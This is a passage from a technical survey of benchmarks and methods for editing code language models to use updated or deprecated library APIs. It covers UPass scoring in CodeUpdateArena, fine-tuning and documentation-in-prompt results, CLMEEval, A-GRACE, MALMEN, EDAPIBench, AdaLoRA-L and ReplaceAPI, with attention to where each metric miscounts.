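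| `math.pow(1 + r, n)` | fail | fail | no |

The old `math.pow` has no parameter called `inverse`, so the first line raises a `TypeError` in the second run. The next two lines give the right value with either version. A model could have written either of them before the update existed.

The line `1 / math.pow(1 + r, n)` calls the updated function, `math.pow`, and passes every test, but doesn't use the new parameter. A check that only searched for the function's name would wrongly count the edit as successful.

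Liu and colleagues install an update by putting the new function's code at the top of the program and assigning it to the function's name in the library. For NumPy's sorting function `argsort`, for example, the statement is `setattr(numpy, "argsort", argsort)`. Any later call to `numpy.argsort` runs the new version.

CodeUpdateArena calls the resulting score UPass@k. It uses the Pass@k formula, but c, the number of successful samples, includes only programs that pass with the new function and fail with the old one. Suppose a model produces five answers to the investor's problem, the four in the table and a second copy of `1 / (1 + r) ** n`. Four of them pass with the new function, but only one of those fails with the old one.

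- For k = 1, Pass@1 is 4/5 = 0.8 and UPass@1 is 1/5 = 0.2.
- For k = 2, every pair contains a passing program, so Pass@2 is 1.0. Of the ten pairs, six lack the answer with `inverse=True`, so UPass@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4.
- For k = 5, both scores are 1.0.

Liu and colleagues drew five samples per problem, so their UPass@5 is the share of problems for which at least one of the five programs depended on the update.

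### Why the tests needed literal answers

When GPT-4 wrote the tests, it often used the updated function to compute the expected answer. A test for the investor's problem contained this line:

```python
expected_result = math.pow(1 + r, n, inverse=True)
```

This works in the first run. In the second run, the old `math.pow` doesn't accept `inverse`, so the test itself crashes and every program fails, including `1 / (1 + r) ** n`. Because that program passed with the new function and failed with the old one, it counts as a success even though it never uses `math.pow`.

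Liu and colleagues fixed this in 4,114 of the 4,221 tests by computing each answer once and writing the value into the test. They had some help from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet where the answer was a large array or a complicated object. The correction greatly changed the scores of models that had received no information about the updates.

| Model, without any information about the update | UPass@5 before the correction (%) | UPass@5 after it (%) |
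|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 | 29.4 | 6.4 |

More than three quarters of each original score came from the faulty tests. Pass@5 changed by less than one percentage point for all three models, so the problem was not visible in the ordinary pass rate.

### Training on documentation and training on usage examples

Liu and colleagues didn't test ROME or MEMIT, because library functions don't fit the subject-relation-object triples that those methods require. GRACE and some other methods don't require triples, but their designers tuned them for short answers, typically under ten tokens, while the reference solutions in CodeUpdateArena average about 175. Liu and colleagues add that these methods had not proved effective in similar tasks with ordinary text. These are reasons to expect poor results, but the paper didn't measure how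 the methods perform.

Instead, they fine-tuned three open models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Each update started from a fresh copy of the model, so these are single edits. They compared two kinds of training text:

- *Documentation.* The model trained on the description and docstring of the update, much as if it had read the release notes.
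- *Usage examples.* The model trained on two solved problems that use the update, each repeated twice, together with two solved problems from another, randomly chosen update. The test problem was always a different one.

CodeUpdateArena also tested putting the documentation in the prompt, without any training. To measure specificity, it ran edited models on 82 HumanEval problems unrelated to the updates. DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, had these results.

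| Condition | Pass@5 with the new function (%) | UPass@5 (%) | HumanEval Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64.3 | 6.4 | 67.1 |
| Documentation in the prompt | 70.7 | 22.1 | unchanged |
| Fine-tuned on documentation | 65.4 | 7.0 | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuned on usage examples | 61.3 | 47.2 | 37.3 |

The unedited model solved nearly two thirds of the problems, but mostly with programs that also work with the old library. Fine-tuning on documentation that fully described the new behaviour hardly changed either score, and the model still didn't use that behaviour. Liu and colleagues point to similar findings for facts, where a model trained to repeat a statement often can't apply it elsewhere.

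Fine-tuning on usage examples raised UPass@5 to 47.2% but slightly reduced Pass@5, which was the lowest of the four conditions. Among the problems the model solved at least once, the share with a solution that depended on the update rose from 10% to 77%.

Training caused a large loss of general ability in two of the models. After training on six examples, four of which were repeats or unrelated to the update, DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5's HumanEval Pass@1 fell from 67.1% to 37.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 39.8% to 17.0%. The older DeepSeek-Coder-v1 rose slightly, from 49.3% to 52.5%, while its UPass@5 went from 5.2% to 44.0%. The method therefore does not always cause this loss, but Liu and colleagues do not explain why the two DeepSeek models differ. They found that DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5's HumanEval score fell even with very small training steps, and that both models needed fairly large steps before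 training did better than putting documentation in the prompt.

Training on usage examples helped even when none of them showed the update being tested. In a smaller experiment with one problem per update, DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 scored 4.3% on UPass@5 before training and 50.3% after training on the standard mixture. When Liu and colleagues trained it only on examples of other updates, it still reached 21.1%, about the same as with documentation in the prompt (21.7%). GPT-4 wrote all the updates, and many may resemble one another, for instance by adding a true-or-false option with an obvious name, which a model could learn to guess. If that happened, the same training would probably help less with real library changes, which come from many authors.

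### Documentation in the prompt

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only with documentation in the prompt, since they had no access to the models' weights. The documentation helped these two models much more than it helped the small models.

| Model | Pass@5, no documentation (%) | Pass@5, documentation (%) | UPass@5, no documentation (%) | UPass@5, documentation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
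| GPT-4 | 74.5 | 83.0 | 5.7 | 57.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 | 77.2 | 3.6 | 71.9 |

GPT-4 solved more problems, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the update to solve them much more often. With the documentation provided, GPT-4 found a solution for 26% of the problems without any of its passing programs depending on the update. For Claude the figure was about 5%.

The prompt in these cases describes the update and then sets the problem, but it doesn't tell the model to use the new feature, so GPT-4's answers didn't violate any instruction. The prompt also includes the unit tests, which show what the right answers look like and make it easier to solve the problem some other way. A programmer who only wants working code might be happy with `1 / (1 + r) ** n`, but that answer doesn't show whether the model has taken in the update.

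These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far better at programming. Given documentation, current models would probably score well above the 71.9% reached in 2024.

### What the two runs miscount

UPass rests on the assumption that a program uses the update if and only if it works with the new library and fails with the old one. This assumption holds in most cases for the `inverse` parameter, but less well for some other kinds of changes.

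| Kind of change | Program | New library | Old library | Counts? | Has the model used the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New required parameter | `bin(n, prefix_required=True)` | pass | fail | yes | yes |
| New optional parameter | `1 / math.pow(1 + r, n, inverse=False)` | pass | fail | yes | in name only |
| Reordered parameters | `shutil.move(src=a, dst=b)` | pass | pass | no | not needed |
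| Changed return type | takes the first element only if `math.sqrt` returns a tuple | pass | pass | no | yes |
| Rename | `np.prod(x)` | pass | pass | no | yes |
| Changed default | the old call, unaltered | pass | fail | yes | no |

UPass doesn't credit a correct switch to a new name if the old library already contains that name. NumPy had `np.prod` before it removed `np.product`, so code that correctly uses `np.prod` runs with either version and gets no credit. Many real deprecations involve such an overlap, so the two-run test suits them poorly. CodeUpdateArena avoids the problem by leaving deprecations out.

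Code that deliberately supports both versions also scores zero. A program that checks whether `math.sqrt` returned a tuple before taking the first element handles the change correctly and keeps working for users who haven't upgraded, and many library authors would prefer it.

A changed default creates the opposite error. Scikit-learn's new default for `gamma` made an unaltered program far more accurate, so that program could pass an accuracy test with the new library and fail it with the old one. A model never trained on the change would get full credit for writing the same call as before. This may partly explain why unedited models score between 4% and 8% on UPass@5 instead of zero. Lucky guesses and the 107 tests without literal answers could also contribute.

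The way Liu and colleagues install an update can cause errors too. They replace the function `numpy.argsort` but not the array method of the same name. If an update adds `reverse` to the function, the call `x.argsort(reverse=True)` still fails in both runs, although the maintainers of a real library would probably have changed both.

Despite these gaps, the second run excludes most of the workarounds that Pass@k counts as passes, and it needs no rules about what a correct call looks like. Chhetri and colleagues instead check directly whether a passing program uses the edited API.

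### Later attempts to train the update into the model

In 2026, *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* reported UPass scores for a training method called CoRSA. Like Liu and colleagues' method, CoRSA trains LoRA matrices, but it adds a loss term that trains the model to give the new answer rather than the outdated one. It also steers training towards weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, so that later updates are less likely to undo earlier ones.

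On Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, CoRSA reached a UPass@5 of 34.5%, compared with 27.8% for ordinary LoRA training and 22.1% for documentation in the prompt. HumanEval Pass@1 fell only from 62.8% to 59.2%. Ordinary LoRA training did almost as well, at 58.5%, so the new loss is not the main reason the drop was small. The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, was fifty times lower than the one Liu and colleagues used, and this may explain more of the difference from their results. The models also differ, so we can't tell from these scores whether CoRSA would beat the 47.2% from 2024.

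Other researchers objected to invented updates. In *CODESYNC*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) compared function signatures in older and newer versions of six libraries, including pandas, PyTorch and the web framework Flask, and found about 6,000 changes. They kept the 220 functions, methods and class initialisers they could find at least 15 real calls for on GitHub. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote each call in an old and a new form. For each API, ten pairs went into the training set and five into the test set.

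They trained five open models in five ways. Two were ordinary fine-tuning, with and without LoRA. The other three (DPO, ORPO and SimPO) are forms of preference training, in which the model sees the old and the new call side by side and learns to favour the new one. The tests had three forms:

- completing the arguments of a call
- correcting an outdated call
- choosing the right call from four options

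Wang and colleagues scored the first two tasks by how closely the generated text matched the updated call, using text-overlap measures such as BLEU. They didn't run any of the generated calls. For the multiple-choice task they report Pass@k, which here means the chance of picking the right option at least once in k attempts, rather than the chance of passing unit tests.

Training raised every model's BLEU score on the completion task. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from 5.9 to 23.9 with SimPO, above the untrained Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19.3). But results sometimes differed sharply between tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B rose from 6.0 to 25.0 on completion, while its multiple-choice Pass@1 fell from 31.3% to 7.7%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. Wang and colleagues found that the model had become worse at following instructions and no longer answered in the required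 format. Neither BLEU nor multiple-choice Pass@1 measures how often the model's calls would run.

The real updates are also biased. Wang and colleagues matched functions by name and compared their parameters, so they could not find functions that were renamed or whose behavior changed while the signature stayed the same. If an update only adds an optional parameter, the old call may still work but loses points for not matching the new one.

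### Training the model to use documentation

Fine-tuning on each update requires retraining whenever a library changes. *ReCode* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models to make better use of documentation in the prompt, whatever the update. The team collected about 1,800 real changes from the release notes of nine Python libraries. For each change, GPT-4 wrote the same code with the old and the new API, and five students with a software background checked the results. During training, the model receives the release note and the old code and must produce the new code.

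Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward for a correct migration is

R = 3.5 × similarity − 1.5 if the code parses, and R = −2 if it doesn't

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when fewer changes would turn the answer into the reference code. An answer with a similarity of 0.8 earns 1.3 points, and a perfect copy earns 2. The model gains another point if it follows the required output format and loses one if it doesn't.

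The gradual scale matters because the training algorithm, GRPO, samples eight answers to each task and compares each reward with the group's average. If all eight receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task. This happens often when only an exact copy earns a high reward, because usually none of the eight is exact. When each reward was combined with a syntax check, similarity raised Pass@1 on CodeUpdateArena by 7.4 points, compared with 1.1 for exact matching.

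Wu and colleagues tested the trained models on CodeUpdateArena with documentation in the prompt. Training with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, worked best, raising Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's Pass@1 from 67.3% to 78.7%. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model without this training scored slightly lower, at 78.2%. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, the DAPO-trained model lost 2.4 points, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered the score by more than ten.

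These are plain pass rates, not UPass, so they count the additional solutions whether or not they use the updates. One of Wu and colleagues' examples suggests that at least some do. The update lets `math.degrees` convert gradians, a unit in which a right angle measures 100. Before training, the model ignored the update and attempted the conversion itself, using the wrong formula. After training, it called `math.degrees(angle, unit)`. But if the untrained model had used the correct factor of 0.9 degrees per gradian, its program would also have counted as a pass under Pass@1.

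Wu and colleagues' scores are also hard to compare with those from 2024, because they corrected mistakes in the benchmark. In one problem, the documentation called the units "radians" and "degrees" while the tests used the singular. In another, nothing explained what a parameter was for. Liu and colleagues had found wrong tests in 13 of 66 problems that GPT-4 failed in an early version. Wu and colleagues report that the corrections raised the Pass@1 of DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 from 46.8% to 59.1%, but the 46.8% comes from Liu and colleagues' test without documentation. With documentation, the model originally scored 50.9%. Wu and colleagues also changed the prompt, asking the model to reason first and leaving out the unit tests. The effect of the corrections alone is therefore unknown, and probably smaller than the reported 12 points.

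### Real APIs and a monitor for calls, 2026

In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested documentation on real APIs that libraries had added or changed since the end of 2023. Their main set has 1,670 tasks covering 856 APIs. They kept only tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed in all three attempts without documentation, so the tasks concern things this particular model didn't know.

They replaced the run against the old library with a monitor that records calls. A program passes if it runs without error, calls the target API and makes the same calls to it as the reference solution. This check works for renames and completely new functions, but it may reject a correct program that calls the API in a different, equally valid way.

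With this score, Liu, Peng and colleagues compared what different kinds of documentation do for the model when they appear in the prompt.

| Information in the prompt | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Description of how the API works | 3.2 |
| Name and parameters | 43.0 |
| Source code | 50.0 |
| Usage examples | 67.2 |
| Usage examples, name and parameters | 69.5 |
| All of these | 71.4 |

Usage examples were the most useful single item, as they had been for fine-tuning in 2024. Adding the name and parameters to the examples raised the result from 61.2% to 71.4% for APIs whose parameters had changed, but made almost no difference for entirely new APIs. An example of a changed function may look much like the calls the model already knows, so a list of parameters helps it identify the difference.

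In all these tests the model received the right documentation. When a search system had to find it among the documentation for other APIs, Pass@1 with all the information dropped from 71.4% to 51.0%. Failed searches explain only part of the drop, because even on tasks where the right API was among the five search results, the model scored 6.4 points lower than when it received only the documentation it needed.

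Liu, Peng and colleagues also trained the model on 80% of the APIs and tested it on 348 tasks that involve the remaining APIs. RAFT, in the table below, is a form of fine-tuning for models that work with retrieved documents.

| Method | Pass@1 without documentation (%) | Pass@1 with documentation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.3 | 71.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.3 | 82.8 |
| RAFT | 1.7 | 85.3 |
| GRACE | 0.3 | 70.1 |
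| MEMIT | 1.7 | 72.1 |

Fine-tuning made the model better at using documentation, as reinforcement learning had in the work of Wu and colleagues. Here the monitor also detected fewer workarounds. When given the documentation, the model wrote its own version of the function in 6.9% of tasks before fine-tuning and in 0.3% after either kind of fine-tuning.

GRACE and MEMIT made no significant difference. The edits covered different APIs from those in the test, and an edit about one function gives a model no information about another function's parameters. The two methods' low scores without documentation are therefore not evidence that they fail to teach an API.

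## Scoring edits by the text of the generated call: CLMEEval and EDAPIBench, 2024 to 2026

CLMEEval and EDAPIBench, two benchmarks for editing code models, compare an edited model's output with a reference text and do not run the calls it writes. Running code requires tests and the right version of every library it uses, which is hard to arrange for thousands of pieces of real code. Comparing text lets the benchmarks cover ROME, MEMIT, PMET and GRACE, which CodeUpdateArena left out, and EDAPIBench uses APIs that libraries have actually deprecated.

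### CLMEEval

Li and colleagues built CLMEEval for *Model Editing for LLMs4Code*. It consists of two datasets:

- *CoNaLa-Edit* contains 21,055 short descriptions of programming tasks, each with a Python snippet from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The model reads the description and writes the snippet.
- *CodeSearchNet-Edit* contains 16,020 Python functions from GitHub with their comments. The model reads the function and writes the comment.

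They applied constrained fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT, PMET, GRACE and MALMEN (explained below) to three code models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and scored the results on four criteria:

- *Effectiveness* is performance on the edited prompts, which is the same as reliability.
- *Generalization* is performance on reworded prompts. A language model rephrased the descriptions, and a program renamed the variables in the functions.
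- *Specificity* is how often the model gives the same answer as before on five similar but unrelated prompts.
- *Fluency* measures how varied the model's text is, so a model that keeps repeating itself scores low.

For the first three, the strictest measure is *exact match*, the share of outputs identical to the reference. These are the results for CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, on CoNaLa-Edit. A-GRACE is Li and colleagues' variant of GRACE.

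| Method | Edited prompts (%) | Reworded prompts (%) | Unrelated prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 4.8 | 0.5 | 68.6 |
| ROME | 48.2 | 37.8 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 8.2 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| PMET | 12.0 | 16.1 | 0.1 |
| MALMEN | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| GRACE | 93.7 | 0.0 | 92.9 |
| A-GRACE | 93.6 | 64.5 | 37.5 |

ROME had left most neighbouring facts intact in GPT-2 XL, but here it changed nearly every answer to unrelated prompts. The new answers had almost nothing in common with the model's earlier ones. They scored only 2.0 out of 100 on BLEU, which gives credit for partial overlap, so the strictness of exact match doesn't explain the result.

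Most methods did better at editing comments than at editing code. ROME reached 73.9% on the edited functions but still scored zero on unrelated ones. The comments average 57 tokens and the code snippets 30, so the length of the target can't be the only reason code is hard to edit.

The scores also depend on the settings. Li and colleagues took most of their settings from earlier work on Llama 2, a general language model, and used the same settings for all three code models. Constrained fine-tuning then matched 4.8% of the edited snippets in CodeLlama but 68.4% in CodeQwen1.5, a model of the same size. A low score in the table may therefore mean only that the settings did not suit the model.

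Exact match rejects some correct answers too. Li and colleagues examined 50 CodeLlama outputs that differed from the reference and found that 45 differed in meaning. The other five (10%) were presumably acceptable, while only 0.3% of the unedited model's answers counted as correct under exact match. Some references also contain details that no reader could guess from the prompt. One description asks for two series to be plotted with the label "Model (k=2)" but doesn't mention line color or style, and the reference includes `'--k'`, which makes the line black and dashed.

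### A-GRACE

GRACE applies a stored edit only when a new prompt's hidden state lies within a set radius of the edit's key. In CLMEEval this almost never happened for reworded prompts. Li and colleagues found that in CodeLlama a reworded prompt was on average 12.1 away from the original, while a similar but unrelated prompt was only 10.6 away. The starting radius was 1. Enlarging it would not have helped, because a radius that included most of the reworded prompts would also have included most of the unrelated ones.

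A-GRACE therefore computes the key differently. GRACE uses the hidden state at the last token, whereas A-GRACE averages the hidden states of all the tokens and passes the result through an encoder, a small network with two layers. Li and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of prompts, with a loss that depends on the distance d between their keys:

- for a prompt and its reworded version, the loss is d²
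- for a prompt and an unrelated one, the loss is max(m − d, 0)²

For CoNaLa-Edit, the margin m is 1.3. A reworded prompt at a distance of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the loss, and an unrelated prompt at the same distance adds 0.64. An unrelated prompt more than 1.3 away adds nothing. Training thus pulls rewordings together and pushes unrelated prompts apart. Averaging and the trained encoder are both necessary, because CodeLlama's score on reworded descriptions did not exceed 0.1% with averaging alone or when only the last token was encoded.

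After training, reworded prompts were 0.76 away on average and unrelated ones 1.12. Reworded prompts should be closer, but the distances to unrelated prompts varied a lot (standard deviation 0.56). Since A-GRACE also starts with a radius of 1, many unrelated prompts must still fall inside it. That is probably why CodeLlama's specificity on CoNaLa-Edit dropped from 92.9% to 37.5%.

Li and colleagues conclude that A-GRACE improves generalization without significantly affecting other aspects. This is true for comments, where specificity stayed above 91% in CodeLlama, but not for code, where it fell by at least 49 points in all three models. The 76.6% average they report for reworded descriptions covers both datasets, and the average for descriptions alone is 61.2%. They chose the final version of the encoder by its test-set performance, which may make these scores slightly too high.

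### MALMEN

*Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) introduced MALMEN, a method for inserting thousands of facts at once. For each edit, MALMEN computes the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use. A second network, called a hypernetwork, turns this gradient into proposed weight changes, one for each token of the edit.

MALMEN then has to combine the proposals. An earlier method, MEND, added them up, but proposals for similar keys can cancel out. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. One edit should raise the output by 1 for the key (1, 0), and its proposal is to add (1, 0) to the weights. Another should lower the output by 1 for the key (0.8, 0.6), and its proposal is to add (−0.8, −0.6). The sum is (0.2, −0.6), which raises the first output by only 0.2 and lowers the second by only 0.2.

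MALMEN looks for a single change that has the intended effect on every key. In the example this is (1, −3), which changes the first output by 1 and the second by 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. In general, the change is

S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where the columns of U are the keys, the columns of D are the intended changes in output, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The formula resembles MEMIT's, with λI in the place of the old keys that MEMIT protects.

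MALMEN trains a hypernetwork to produce edits that give correct answers to reworded prompts and leave answers to unrelated prompts unchanged, so it directly targets generalization and specificity. This training needs a large set of example edits. Li and colleagues trained MALMEN on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It was the fastest method in their study, at about two seconds per edit, but one of the least accurate.

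### How EDAPIBench collects deprecated calls

Most snippets in CLMEEval do not involve changed APIs, and Li and colleagues edited the model for every snippet, whether or not it could already produce an acceptable answer. Lin and colleagues built EDAPIBench in four steps to test only necessary edits.

1. *Finding the code.* They took 145 pairs of deprecated and replacement APIs from earlier work on eight Python libraries, including PyTorch, TensorFlow, pandas and NumPy. They then searched open-source repositories for functions that call the replacements, and found 65,596. The lines before the call became the prompt, and the line with the call became the reference.
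2. *Keeping the mistakes.* Each model completed each prompt three times. Lin and colleagues kept a prompt only if the model wrote the deprecated call every time.
3. *Rewriting the prompts.* OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrote each prompt according to 14 rules that change the look of the code but not its behaviour. Two of the researchers checked the results.
4. *Adding other prompts.* For every edit, they picked another prompt from the benchmark that needs the same replacement API, as well as five similar pieces of code that involve neither the old API nor the new one.

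The models were Qwen2.5-Coder (3 billion parameters), CodeGemma (2 billion) and DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion). Qwen2.5-Coder had 1,401 prompts left after the second step, about 2% of the total. This figure isn't comparable with the 37.4% of deprecated calls that the same earlier work found for GPT-3.5. Every prompt in EDAPIBench comes from a function whose programmer used the new API, so the surrounding code probably makes the new call more likely.

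The most useful addition is a test on another piece of code that needs the same API, which Lin and colleagues call "portability". In one pair of prompts, the edited function computes a basis for a set of points and the other function performs a principal component analysis. Both need `torch.linalg.svd()`.

### Matching the line and matching the name

Lin and colleagues report exact match for the whole line that the model writes. They also introduce *API exact match*, which only requires the line to contain the right API name. Suppose the reference is

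```python
U, S, Vh = torch.linalg.svd(X, full_matrices=False)
```

A model could write any of the following lines instead.

| Generated line | Exact match | API exact match | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| `u, s, vt = torch.linalg.svd(X, full_matrices=False)` | no | yes | Correct, if later lines use the same names |
| `U, S, V = torch.linalg.svd(X, full_matrices=False)` | no | yes | Runs, but later code that expects the old `V` gets its transpose |
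| `U, S, Vh = torch.linalg.svd(X, some=True)` | no | yes | `TypeError`: `some` belongs to the old function |
| `U, S, V = torch.svd(X)` | no | no | Works for as long as PyTorch keeps the old function |

The first three lines receive the same two scores, although one is correct, one can silently give wrong results and one crashes. The second line differs because the old function returned the matrix V, while the new one returns its transpose (for complex numbers, the conjugate transpose).

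A call can also be correct when its function name differs from the reference. Lin and colleagues mention a case in which the reference used `torch.linalg.eig` and the model wrote `torch.linalg.eigvalsh`, which returns only the eigenvalues and assumes a symmetric (or Hermitian) matrix. This is a sensible choice if the program has such a matrix and needs only its eigenvalues, but it scores zero on both measures.

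### AdaLoRA

Lin and colleagues tested all the methods in CLMEEval, including A-GRACE, and added AlphaEdit, LoRA and AdaLoRA. AlphaEdit is a locate-then-edit method that restricts the weight change to directions that hardly affect a sample of existing knowledge. LoRA and AdaLoRA are general fine-tuning methods.

The change that LoRA adds to each weight matrix is the product of two small matrices. Its rank, which is the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change, is the same everywhere. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AdaLoRA*, argued that some matrices matter more than others for a given task and should get a larger share. AdaLoRA writes the change to a matrix as

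W = W₀ + PΛQ

Each column of P, together with the matching row of Q, defines one direction of change. Λ is a diagonal matrix whose entries set the weight of each direction. During training, AdaLoRA estimates how much each direction contributes to reducing the loss and sets the entries for the least useful ones to zero. With a budget of four directions for two matrices, LoRA would give each matrix two, while AdaLoRA might give one matrix three and the other one. AdaLoRA keeps P and Q intact, so a direction whose entry was set to zero can return later.

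### Results on real deprecated APIs

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder. Every column gives API exact match except the second-to-last, which gives exact match for the whole line. For unrelated code, the score is the share of prompts on which the model still outputs the same API as before the edit.

| Method | Edited prompts (%) | Rewritten prompts (%) | Different code, name (%) | Different code, whole line (%) | Unrelated code (%) |
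|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| ROME | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 43.8 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 91.4 |
| PMET | 5.9 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 96.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 7.1 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 85.2 |
| GRACE | 97.8 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 99.2 |
| A-GRACE | 96.2 | 88.3 | 47.6 | 10.5 | 97.8 |
| MALMEN | 53.8 | 48.6 | 42.9 | 9.4 | 61.2 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 58.4 | 48.8 | 16.2 | 5.9 | 96.9 |
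| LoRA | 24.0 | 17.4 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 11.7 | 49.2 |

The unedited model scores slightly above zero on the edited prompts because its output varies a little between runs, even though Lin and colleagues set it to choose the most probable token each time.

GRACE memorised the edited prompts almost perfectly, but it did no better than the unedited model on different code that needs the same API. If Lin and colleagues had tested only the edited prompts and unrelated code, GRACE would have looked like the best method. In CodeGemma, however, it named the right API on only 24.2% of the edited prompts.

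The four locate-then-edit methods barely changed which API the model named. Lin and colleagues used the code before the call as the key and the line with the call as the value. They think the methods failed because code has no clear equivalent of a subject and a relation. ROME matched 0.4% of the edited lines here, compared with 48.2% of the edited snippets in the earlier test on CodeLlama. The models and the tasks both differ, so it isn't clear which accounts for the gap.

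AdaLoRA was the best method on different code in all three models, scoring 71.4% in Qwen2.5-Coder, 74.2% in CodeGemma and 58.0% in DeepSeek-Coder. But on about half of the unrelated prompts, it named a different API than before. LoRA did much worse on everything. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its fixed rank, but the main cause seems more likely to be the learning rate, which was the same as AdaLoRA's and probably too high for LoRA. On unrelated code, LoRA's BLEU score was 0.1 out of 100, so the model had practically stopped writing anything like its earlier output. LoRA had worked much better on CodeUpdateArena.

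For different code, AdaLoRA wrote the right name on 71.4% of the prompts but the whole reference line on only 11.7%. On the 59.7% of prompts where the name was right but the line didn't match, the difference could be a harmless variable name or a wrong argument. Lin and colleagues note that models of up to 3 billion parameters rarely match more than 30% of lines in ordinary code completion, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean the calls are wrong.

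Measures of partial overlap can also miss whether an edit worked. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of tokens that two texts share in the same order. On different code, editing with AdaLoRA raised the ROUGE-L score only from 62.9 to 64.2, although the share of correct names rose from 2.6% to 71.4%. Most of a line consists of variables and punctuation that stay the same whichever API the model calls.

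With A-GRACE, ROUGE-L on different code fell to 38.2, well below the unedited model's score, even though the edited model produced the right API name far more often. A likely reason is that the stored value makes the model repeat the line from the edited example, including variables that don't exist in the new program. Such a line would contain the right API but fail with a `NameError`.

### Choosing which layers to edit: AdaLoRA-L

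AdaLoRA changes the attention parts of every layer. Lin and colleagues suspected that this disturbs general knowledge, and designed AdaLoRA-L to edit only some of the layers. It scores each layer by how strongly its weights affect the model's prediction of the new API name:

Sᵢ = average of (∂L/∂w)² over all the editable weights w in layer i

L is the loss on the tokens of the new name only. A small adjustment to a weight with a large gradient would change the loss considerably. If a layer had only two weights, with gradients 0.3 and −0.1, its score would be (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05. AdaLoRA-L averages each layer's scores over all the prompts for an API, then compares the APIs.

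| Layer | Score for API A | Score for API B | What AdaLoRA-L does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | Never edits it |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | Edits it for A |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | Edits it for B |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Leaves it alone |

In this invented example, layer 1 matters for both APIs, so Lin and colleagues would call it a common layer and assume that it holds general knowledge. Layers 2 and 3 are each specific to one API. In the 36-layer Qwen2.5-Coder, AdaLoRA-L protects eight common layers and edits eight specific ones.

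Specificity in Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 49.2% to 88.1%. On different code, the share of correct names rose from 71.4% to 74.3%, and whole-line matches rose from 11.7% to 21.4%. The other two models also improved on all three scores. An edit took 3.8 seconds on average, a second less than with AdaLoRA. Scoring the layers took a few minutes at most and was done once per model.

The gain in specificity could come from editing fewer layers, so it doesn't prove that the common layers store general knowledge. AdaLoRA-L edits far fewer layers than AdaLoRA, and Lin and colleagues found that specificity falls as the number of edited layers grows. Protecting more of the common layers raised specificity while the number of edited layers stayed the same, so the choice of layers seems to matter too. Protecting more of them also lowered performance on different code. Comparing AdaLoRA-L with edits to eight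 randomly chosen layers would help separate the effect of which layers are edited from the effect of how many are.

### ReplaceAPI

ReplaceAPI, which comes from the same earlier work as the list of deprecated APIs, corrects the model's output without changing its weights. It searches each completion for names on the list. When it finds one, it deletes the old name and everything after it, inserts the new name, and lets the model continue from there.

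If the model writes `U, S, V = torch.svd(X)`, ReplaceAPI changes the line to `U, S, V = torch.linalg.svd` and the model completes it, and may well add `(X)`. The function name is then correct, but `V` now holds the transpose of what it held before, and nothing in the part of the line that ReplaceAPI kept indicates this change.

The following scores are for Qwen2.5-Coder, with API exact match first in each cell and exact match for the whole line second.

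| Method | Edited prompts (%) | Rewritten prompts (%) | Different code (%) | Unrelated code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2 / 63.9 | 90.8 / 42.4 | 74.3 / 21.4 | 88.1 / 76.9 |
| ReplaceAPI | 97.8 / 22.8 | 84.4 / 17.9 | 97.2 / 22.8 | 99.2 / 93.5 |

ReplaceAPI did worse on rewritten prompts because the model didn't write the old call in response to some of them, so there was nothing to replace. On different code, ReplaceAPI named the right API much more often than AdaLoRA-L.

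Lin and colleagues argue that AdaLoRA-L is better at producing calls with correct parameters because it matched the whole line on 63.9% of the edited prompts, compared with 22.8% for ReplaceAPI. But AdaLoRA-L had trained on those lines, and the rewritten prompts have much the same answers. On different code, ReplaceAPI matched more whole lines than AdaLoRA-L in Qwen2.5-Coder (22.8% against 21.4%), CodeGemma (22.7% against 17.1%) and DeepSeek-Coder (14.2% against 10.3%).

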